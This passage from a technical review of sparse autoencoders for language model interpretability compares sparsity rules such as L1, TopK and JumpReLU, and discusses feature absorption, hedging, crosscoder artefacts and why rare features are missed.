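Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B with an average of 16, 32 or 64 active latents. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but with 32 or 64 active latents, JumpReLU's reconstructions harmed the model's next-token predictions less. By the end of 2024, L1 was clearly behind, while the ranking of the other rules depended on the model and the measure.

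Some of these measures overstate the quality of every SAE. The Gated comparison used "loss recovered", which compares how much the model's loss rises when an SAE's reconstructions replace the activation vector with how much it rises when zeros do. Zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet when its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

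Better reconstruction also brought little visible gain in interpretability. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from judged whether each of 342 latents from Gated and L1 SAEs was interpretable, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents and gave the three designs similar ratings, but five latents per SAE may have been too few to detect modest differences.

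Gao and colleagues found a clearer difference with an automatic method that describes each latent by short token patterns. The share of activations these patterns captured was over 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for L1 latents, while their precision was at least 90% as high for TopK latents. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

### A 2026 test of the activation function

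The 2024 comparisons trained each design separately, with different losses and settings. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) instead started from SAEs released by others and replaced the fixed function that turns readings into strengths with a trainable one. All latents share this function, a ratio of two polynomials with 18 coefficients and two scales. The team then trained the whole SAE further while holding L0 at its original value. As a control, they repeated the training with the function frozen.

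The results below are for SAEs with 4,096 latents on one layer of Pythia-160m, with squared errors multiplied by 100:

| Original rule | L0 | Original error | Error after training, function frozen | Error after training, function trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the L1 SAE, the trainable function accounted for 93% of the improvement. It started identical to ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero, similar to the one built into JumpReLU. This is good evidence that a jump suits language model activations better than soft thresholding does. The small gains for JumpReLU and TopK suggest that further changes to the function's shape would help little, at least for reconstruction.

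Better reconstruction did not make the SAE more useful for detecting known properties. Yin and colleagues trained probes on all of an SAE's latents for eight tasks, and the probes' accuracy was 93.69% before the upgrade and 93.71% after it. The probes can combine many latents, so the test doesn't measure whether any single latent matches a feature.

Newer rules do not guarantee that latents will fire. In the same study, only 23% of latents fired on the evaluation data in a released TopK SAE for Pythia-160m with 640 active latents per token. The figure was 26% for a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 314. L0 was unusually high in both, and these figures are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' 7%, because a latent that is silent on one evaluation set may still fire on other data.

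Public SAE collections still use different sparsity rules. Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small use L1, while OpenAI's for the same model use TopK. The 2025 benchmark SAEBench includes L1, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. Google's Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. The SAEs in the 2026 Qwen3 collection by He and colleagues are also trained toward a chosen L0. Differences between latents from these collections may therefore come partly from the sparsity rule.

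### Features that are always on

Every rule so far assumes that a feature is absent most of the time. If a feature is always present, the SAE's constant b can absorb its average strength without activating a latent, leaving a signal that varies above and below that average. Like any property with two opposite poles, this signal needs two latents with opposite directions, and one or the other is active on almost every token. Together they use as much of the L0 budget as 1,000 features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens.

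A threshold can make a signal that is always present look rare. Suppose the signal's variation follows a normal distribution and the threshold is twice the standard deviation. Together, the two latents fire on 4.6% of tokens and carry 26% of the signal's variance. A researcher would see two fairly sparse latents and no sign that the signal is always present.

Latents fire often when the signal is strong enough. Researchers had suspected that these dense latents, usually defined as active on more than 10% of tokens, were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of other latents,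 dense latents appeared as before. The density therefore comes from the model's activity rather than the training procedure.

Many dense latents also formed the opposite pairs predicted above, including most latents active on more than 30% of tokens in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Some pairs tracked a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or text. Others affected how uncertain the model's next-token predictions were, or made words that start with a particular letter more likely.

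One group of latents seemed to change meaning with the context. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which of the two topics each result resembled. At most about 5% of the judgments were unclear when the examples of the topics came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If these latents do bind to whatever topic is current, no fixed label will describe them under any sparsity rule.

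### Features spread over many directions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suppose that reasoning text produces an activation vector with two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along a single direction. The other varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning, and is spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. They prove that the amount of the second part that L1 recovers shrinks exponentially as m grows, even when the dictionary contains all the right directions.

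The reason is that each direction carries less of the signal as m increases, until nearly every strength falls below the threshold. Suppose both parts have a typical size of 1 and the threshold is 0.1. L1 then gives the cue a strength of 0.9, which is 81% of its squared size. For the spread-out part, the normal distribution gives these shares:

| Number of directions | Kept by L1 (soft threshold) | Kept by a hard threshold |
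|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 99% |
| 100 | 15% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 2% |

Hard thresholding loses less of the signal because it does not shrink the values it keeps, but it still loses nearly all of it when the signal is spread across 1,000 directions. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. Their model is deliberately simple. A real SAE could, for example, learn separate latents for common ways of reasoning, which would spread the signal over fewer directions.

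They then tested latents that other researchers' methods would label as reasoning features, taking the 100 whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into non-reasoning text, and between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent passed every test.

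This is strong evidence against the labels, but weaker evidence that sparsity is the cause. The study did not compare sparsity rules, and picking the latents that differ most between two kinds of text would favour obvious word cues in any tool. The criteria were also strict, since a real reasoning feature might still respond to "therefore".

### How L1 made shared concepts look new

Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for a base model and its chat version, are the clearest case of a sparsity rule changing a scientific conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier treated a latent as unique to the chat model if its direction for the base model was close to zero in length. This seemed to give a list of what chat training had added.

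Minder and colleagues identified two ways L1 can produce such latents when the concept exists in both models. In the first, which they call Complete Shrinkage, L1 reduces a short base direction to zero, as described earlier.

The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose a concept has strength 3 on some token and a direction of length 1 in each model. A single shared latent has an L1 penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent give the same reconstruction with a combined penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. L1 therefore doesn't favor either solution, whereas a penalty on the number of active latents favors the shared one, which uses one active latent instead of two.

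Minder and colleagues detect both artefacts with the two checks described earlier, which they call Latent Scaling. Each check divides the scale at which a latent best fits the base model by the scale at which it best fits the chat model, so a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. The check on the reconstruction error detects Complete Shrinkage, and the check on the reconstruction detects Latent Decoupling.

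For the main comparison, they trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They repeated it on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents appeared to exist only in the later model, and how many of these were false by Latent Scaling, with a ratio above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
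|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents had almost the same direction, as Latent Decoupling predicts. However, in 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

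The Complete Shrinkage ratio also rose with firing frequency in the L1 crosscoder, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This resembles the unexplained link between frequency and correction in Wright and Sharkey's refit. The correlation was absent with BatchTopK, which suggests that L1 contributes to it.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels mattered for behaviour. They took the base model's activation vectors, added the contributions of selected latents and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the unmodified chat model's. With all latents added, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured in each response.

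They next ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by how chat-specific they looked based on the lengths of their directions. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had captured the chat model's behaviour about as well, but ranking its latents by direction length picked out the wrong ones.

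Besides using a different sparsity rule, the BatchTopK crosscoder started training with longer directions and explained 88% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 85% for the L1 crosscoder. But the tie between shared and split latents follows directly from the L1 formula, and the same pattern appeared in all five pairs of models, so the sparsity rule is very likely the main cause.

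BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. It ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models, so a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but more of these were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones did not rise. The zeros in the table may partly reflect this bias. After medical training, no latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder looked new when judged by the length of its directions, but 13 had Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2.

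## Does removing shrinkage recover the right features?

Removing shrinkage does not ensure that an SAE learns the right features, because training also determines the dictionary. A wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the right one, even under a sparsity rule that causes no shrinkage. This can happen when, whenever one feature is active, another is too, when the dictionary has too few latents, or when the rule lets too few of them fire.

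### Why merging latents pays

Take a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, the word "short". Every token with the specific feature also has the general one, but many tokens have only the general one. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and both strengths are 1. A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both fire on "short". An SAE can instead replace the specific latent with a merged one that points halfway between the two directions:

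| Dictionary | Strengths on "short" | Sum of strengths (L1) | Number active (L0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | general 1, specific 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged | general 0, merged 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the merged latent described earlier, this one never harms the reconstruction, because the specific feature never appears alone. It still lowers both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents. TopK has no penalty to lower, but merging frees a place for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error. Removing shrinkage therefore doesn't remove the incentive to merge.

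The encoder must also keep the general latent inactive on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows how it can. Let g and s be the directions of the general and specific features. The general latent's encoder weights change from g to g − δs, and the specific latent's direction changes from s to s + δg. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the general latent's strength on "short", which equals 1 − δ, falls from 1 to 0, and the reconstruction stays perfect.

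In their proof, the sum of strengths falls from 2 to 1 because the merged direction gets longer. If every direction keeps length 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Under L1, gradient descent can therefore reach the merged solution in small steps. The number of active latents, by contrast, falls only when the general latent stops activating.

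Chanin and colleagues use the term absorption for this result, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent includes its direction. They first produced it with four perpendicular features and an L1 SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but when the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first feature's latent stopped firing whenever the second was present. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features showed the same pattern without an L1 penalty.

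Absorption can also distort feature strengths. In one test, the general feature's strength varied between tokens. A single merged latent could not match this variation, so the general latent fired weakly to make up the difference. Its activation was 0.22 when the general feature's true strength was 1, and 0 when the true strength was 0.75. Refitting the strengths would not correct this, because they already fit the merged dictionary.

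### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from labelled activation vectors, and found the SAE latent whose encoder weights were most similar to it. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU and so has no L1 shrinkage, but none of them matched the probes' accuracy.

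One latent in layer 3 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (false alarms and misses both lower the score from a perfect 1). It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the first's (0.12), but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

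Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from that latent before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the apparent "starts with S" latent did not capture.

They counted a token as absorbed if three things were true:

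- the probe identified the letter, but all the letter's own latents were silent;
- another latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer;
- that latent's direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent.

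Every SAE in the study showed some absorption, including L1 SAEs for two other models and TopK SAEs for one of them. Chanin and colleagues trained too few L1 and TopK SAEs to show which rule leads to the most absorption. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it misses latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

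A higher L0 reduces absorption. As L0 rose, the first-letter latents missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z scored best at the lowest L0.

### When the dictionary is too small

Distortion can also come from reconstruction error rather than the sparsity rule. Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If there is room for only one latent, reconstruction error can make it a mixture of both features, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging.

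Suppose 30% of tokens have only the general feature, 10% have both features, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along the general direction, the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards the specific direction, the error falls to 0.07. A small tilt ε adds about ε² to the squared error on tokens with the general feature alone but removes about 2ε on tokens with both, so some tilt always lowers the error. In the study, adding an L1 penalty did not remove the mixing.

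Hedging occurs when two features are correlated, even if neither implies the other. The latent for one feature picks up a positive part of the other if they tend to occur together, and a negative part if they tend to occur apart. When the features were independent, the latent stayed correct, and the SAE's constant b absorbed the missing feature's average strength.

An L1 penalty can even help recover the right features. In one test, the second feature was more likely when the first was present but could also occur alone. A weak penalty left the latent as a mix of the two features, while a strong one gave the correct direction. A mixed latent also fires when only the second feature is present, and L1 penalises those extra activations. When the second feature never occurs alone, there are no extra activations to penalise, so L1 doesn't prevent mixing in this way.

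To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, the old latents' directions should shift as they lose those parts. The team compared this shift with the shift along random directions and used a copy of the SAE without new latents to account for the extra training.

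On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had a much smaller effect than changing dictionary size. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because they lack the protection just described. Removing the L1 penalty may therefore correct activation strengths while making some feature directions worse.

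In one case, a new latent learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction detected the "rel" attribute, which such links use. Before the new latent was added, the old one had tracked a mixture of the general attribute and its most common use.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, try to combine the benefits of small and large dictionaries. The first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every level:

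loss = β₁ × (error using the first m₁ latents) + β₂ × (error using the first m₂ latents) + …

In the standard version, every weight β is 1. The smallest level has little room for latents as specific as "short". If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on that word, the squared error at that level rises from 1 to 2 in the example above, so absorption now adds to the loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on synthetic data with general and specific features. An ordinary SAE absorbed the general feature, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size did not.

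The benefit carries over to language models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results from the benchmark SAEBench on Gemma 2 2B, where Matryoshka SAEs had competitive reconstruction and much less absorption than other designs. They also ranked at or near the top at detecting known properties with a few latents. But they need more compute, and two training runs are not guaranteed to find the same general features.

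The inner levels are themselves small dictionaries, so they are subject to hedging. Hedging adds part of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner level too much weight caused hedging, giving it no weight caused absorption, and a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

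They then trained SAEs with five levels on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including probing with a few latents, and still had little absorption. Removal of spurious concepts improved with higher inner weights instead, and they could not explain why. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

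The sparsity penalty can also suppress specific features in Matryoshka training. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a dictionary whose first latent represents a general feature and whose other latents represent what each specific feature adds to it. Under a count penalty with weight λ, a specific latent fires only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ. If the specific feature adds little, only the general latent fires. The argument depends on the first latent aligning with the general feature, which the nested loss alone does not guarantee.

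### When too few latents can fire

Mixing also occurs in a dictionary with enough latents if too few of them can fire. When more features are present than latents can fire, each active latent can reduce the reconstruction error by including parts of features that tend to occur with its own. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, of which two are active on average. It started a BatchTopK SAE from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. When feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, training mixed some of it into each of their latents. When the correlations were negative, those latents gained a negative part of feature 0.

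A larger test had 50 perpendicular features with 11 active on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned all of them. With L0 set to 5, every latent was mixed. Yet the trained SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the correct dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it. BatchTopK does not shrink strengths, so removing shrinkage does not prevent this error.

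The result undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0. At any L0 below the true value, the correct dictionary would score worse on such a plot than a mixed one. This problem applies to the 2024 comparisons of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which relied mainly on better reconstruction at a given L0.

Setting L0 too high also made some latents mix features, but many remained correct. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

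The true number of active features in a language model is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* uses the similarity between latents' directions as an indirect test of whether L0 is set correctly. Mixed latents have more similar directions because they share parts of the same features. A researcher can therefore train SAEs at several values of L0 and look for the range where the average similarity is lowest.

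In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200, across more than 100 tasks. A brief search of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, found that published SAEs often have an L0 below 100. The paper concludes that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, which comes from two small models and one dictionary size. The similarity curve for one Gemma layer was almost flat over a wide range, so the test is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. The estimate of 200 is well above the 25 to 100 at which Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B. They scored one latent at a time, whereas the probes in at least one of the newer tests combined 16. Combining latents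 can compensate for one latent's false positives, so the best L0 may depend on how a researcher plans to use the SAE.

There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a Gemma SAE appeared cleaner than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. The paper's tentative explanation is that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

### Does the level of sparsity matter more than the rule?

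Bal compared L1 and TopK at several levels of sparsity, using the toy model with 32 features in 8 dimensions described earlier. The model had learned to represent 22 of the features and dropped the rest. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a similarity of at least 0.9 to it, ignoring sign. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| L0 | Rule | Squared error | Features recovered |
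|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | TopK | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 4.4 | L1 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| 6.0 | TopK | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 7.9 | L1 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| 9.0 | TopK | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 10.7 | L1 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 12.9 | TopK | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 14.7 | L1 | 0.0031 | 15% |

At an L0 near 4, TopK recovered 100% of the features, 23 percentage points more than L1. Raising TopK's L0 to 9 lowered its recovery by 77 points. At higher L0 values, L1 and TopK recovered about equally few features, although TopK reconstructed the activation vectors far better. At an L0 of 13, TopK's error was about 34 times smaller than at 4, but it recovered only 11% of the features.

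All of these L0 levels were above the true average of about 1.1 active features (22 features, each active 5% of the time). At an L0 of 9 or more, the SAE also had more active latents than the activation vector had entries, so it could fit the vector well with many different dictionaries. Low error was therefore weak evidence that the directions were right. SAEs for language models usually have far fewer active latents than dimensions, so the collapse may be less severe in them.

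The lowest recovery figure also changed when Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter controls on random variation in the computation. TopK with k = 13 then recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%. Bal attributes the change to training reaching different weights. But the original three runs had differed by only a few points, so it is unclear how much retraining would change the figures for higher levels.

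An SAE can achieve full recovery by this measure and still fail to detect some features. In the retrained SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 matching latents never fired when their features were present. Each pointed in the opposite direction to its feature and detected a different feature in that direction. The measure counted both features as recovered because it ignores sign.

Together, *Sparse but Wrong* and Bal's results suggest that the level of sparsity matters at least as much as the rule, though the rule can make a suitable level easier to reach. In the test with 50 features, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing tasks at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

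The hedging results show that dictionary size matters too. If L0 and dictionary size are fixed at unsuitable values, comparing rules may reveal little about which one would find the most features.

### What the recovery theorems assume

Some theorems guarantee that an SAE learns the right dictionary without an L1 penalty, but their assumptions exclude the cases above. Cui and colleagues analyse an SAE that has at least as many latents as there are features and whose encoder and decoder share weights. For this SAE, if overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the true directions are one of the best possible dictionaries, though the features' strengths can still be wrong.

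However, other dictionaries may be as good as the true one. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is the only best one, apart from the order of its latents, in the limit where two features are almost never active together, provided there are as many latents as features and no positive overlaps. In their simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the number of features that activated each latent fell as the features became sparser. All the features were independent, so the theorem does not cover "short" and "starts with S".

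Cui and colleagues also propose a fix that gives less weight to the parts of the reconstruction where many features interfere. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, it raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The score measures how well a language model can describe a latent and then predict where it fires. A merged latent for "short" could score well, so the gain is only weak evidence of better recovery.

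Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a stronger result about training itself. Their method has no sparsity penalty. It adjusts the constant in each latent's encoder to control how often the latent fires. For a simplified version with fixed constants and random feature directions, they prove that training very probably produces a closely aligned latent for every feature. The main conditions are:

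- each token has at most a small, fixed number of features;
- no feature is much rarer than the most common one, or too weak when it occurs;
- there are many more latents than features;
- for any two features, the share of one feature's tokens that also contain the other is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

The last condition is very strict. For 256 features, the limit is 6.25%, and recovery in Chen and colleagues' simulation fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. For a million features, the limit is 0.1%. Even if all the features were independent, a single feature active on more than 0.1% of tokens would exceed that limit. For "short" and "starts with S", the share is 100%.

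The theorem is consistent with absorption and hedging because it shows that an SAE can recover features that rarely occur together, but does not cover related features. The simplified version also leaves out interactions between latents during training, which reduced the number of latents needed in the simulations.

### A larger synthetic test

Most of the synthetic experiments above used between 2 and 256 features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that combines correlated features, general and specific features, and superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to separate good designs from slightly worse ones, and that earlier synthetic data was too small and unrealistic. Every feature in their data is a direction by assumption, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. A design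 that succeeds may still fail on a real model, because real features may break that assumption.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used a version with 16,384 features and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, so three quarters of the features could not have their own latent. It covered five SAE designs at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. It also included deliberately damaged SAEs and an ideal SAE with the true directions and strengths of the first 4,096 features. A reliable quality measure should clearly separate the ideal SAE from the damaged ones.

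SynthSAEBench also revealed a problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which use a more powerful encoder. The encoder chooses latents one at a time, each time selecting the one that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained. These SAEs reconstructed the data better, but they did so by exploiting interference between features rather than learning the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way.

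This complicates the case for replacing the one-pass encoder. An iterative solver worked well in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests when it had the true dictionary, but during training a stronger encoder can reconstruct the data well even from a wrong dictionary, which weakens the training signal that would correct it. Choi and colleagues' method avoided this problem on their own synthetic data. Testing it on SynthSAEBench would help show whether its success depends on easier data.

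## Why are rare features missed?

An SAE can miss a feature that is active on only one token in a million for several reasons. If the dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, using them on common features usually gives the lowest loss. Even if a latent is available, training may not include enough examples for it to learn the right direction. Some latents also die, which a strong L1 penalty can cause, leaving fewer for other features. The choice of penalty affects which features get latents, but under any penalty the SAE learns rare features slowly because training includes few examples of them. A latent that does learn a rare feature may still understate the feature's strength because of regression dilution.

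### What a latent is worth

A latent's value is how much it lowers the average loss. The formulas below are an original calculation for an isolated feature that fires with frequency p and strength g. As before, the squared error is halved.

Without a latent, the feature adds g²/2 to the loss on every token where it is active. Under L1, a latent with the right direction has strength g − λ. It leaves an error of λ²/2 and adds a penalty of λ(g − λ), so it saves g²/2 − λ²/2 − λ(g − λ), which simplifies to (g − λ)²/2. Averaged over all tokens,

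value under L1 = p(g − λ)²/2

Under a count penalty with price κ, the latent removes the whole error and costs κ:

value under a count = p(g²/2 − κ)

The formulas apply to features above the cut-off, which is λ for L1 and √(2κ) for a count. Weaker features are worth nothing to either SAE. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 0.125, both cut-offs are 0.5, so any difference in the ranking comes from shrinkage:

| Feature | Frequency p | Strength g | Value under L1 | Value under a count |
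|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| B | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |

If there is room for only one latent, an L1 SAE has the lowest loss when it represents B, while an SAE with a count penalty should represent A. When the cut-offs are equal, the value of representing a feature of strength g under L1 is (g − λ)/(g + λ) times its value under a count penalty. This factor is 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B, and only 0.09 for a feature of strength 0.6. L1 therefore favours strong features over weak ones more than a count penalty does, which can help a feature that is rare but strong.

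Feature C comes last under both penalties because both formulas multiply by frequency, which can vary by many orders of magnitude. A feature active on one token in a million would need a strength of about 50 to match A's value under L1, and about 87 under a count penalty. Changing the penalty can reorder features of similar value, but it does little for the rarest ones.

TopK and BatchTopK have no explicit sparsity penalty. But each latent they keep displaces another, and the reconstruction error that the displaced latent would have removed acts as the penalty, so the count formula is the better guide to both methods.

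*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) presents a similar model. Every feature has a strength of 1, so a latent is worth about p(1 − λ) under either penalty if the error term isn't halved. An SAE with N latents then has the lowest loss when it represents the N most frequent features. Like the formulas above, the model treats features as perpendicular and ignores absorption.

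They also consider features that take up more than one dimension, such as a property whose values lie on a circle. When they trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens of them. The gains are small but persistent because the closer together two latents are, the less total strength the SAE needs to reconstruct a point midway between them. The strengths sum to 1.41 if the latents are 90 degrees apart, 1.08 at 45 degrees and 1.01 at 15 degrees. If the circular feature is common, adding another latent for it can reduce the loss more than adding one for a rare feature.

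In a simulation with one such feature and many ordinary ones, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. An SAE falls short like this only if the gains from spending extra latents on that one feature fall off slowly enough compared with the frequencies of the other features. When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary, which may be more realistic, the loss levelled off early. They do not know whether SAEs for real models waste latents in this way.

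### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence on frequency in a large language model comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three L1 SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Latents | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
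| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

To test whether a concept had its own latent, the researchers gave the model a prompt ending with the concept and took the five most strongly active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically indicated the concept. The researchers did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), then compared the results with how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the training data.

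In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three curves relating frequency to this chance nearly coincided. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

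They speculate that the rule may reflect Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If an SAE's N alive latents covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, as the allocation model predicts.

The largest SAE left out many concepts that the model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They caution that the reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents may represent it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

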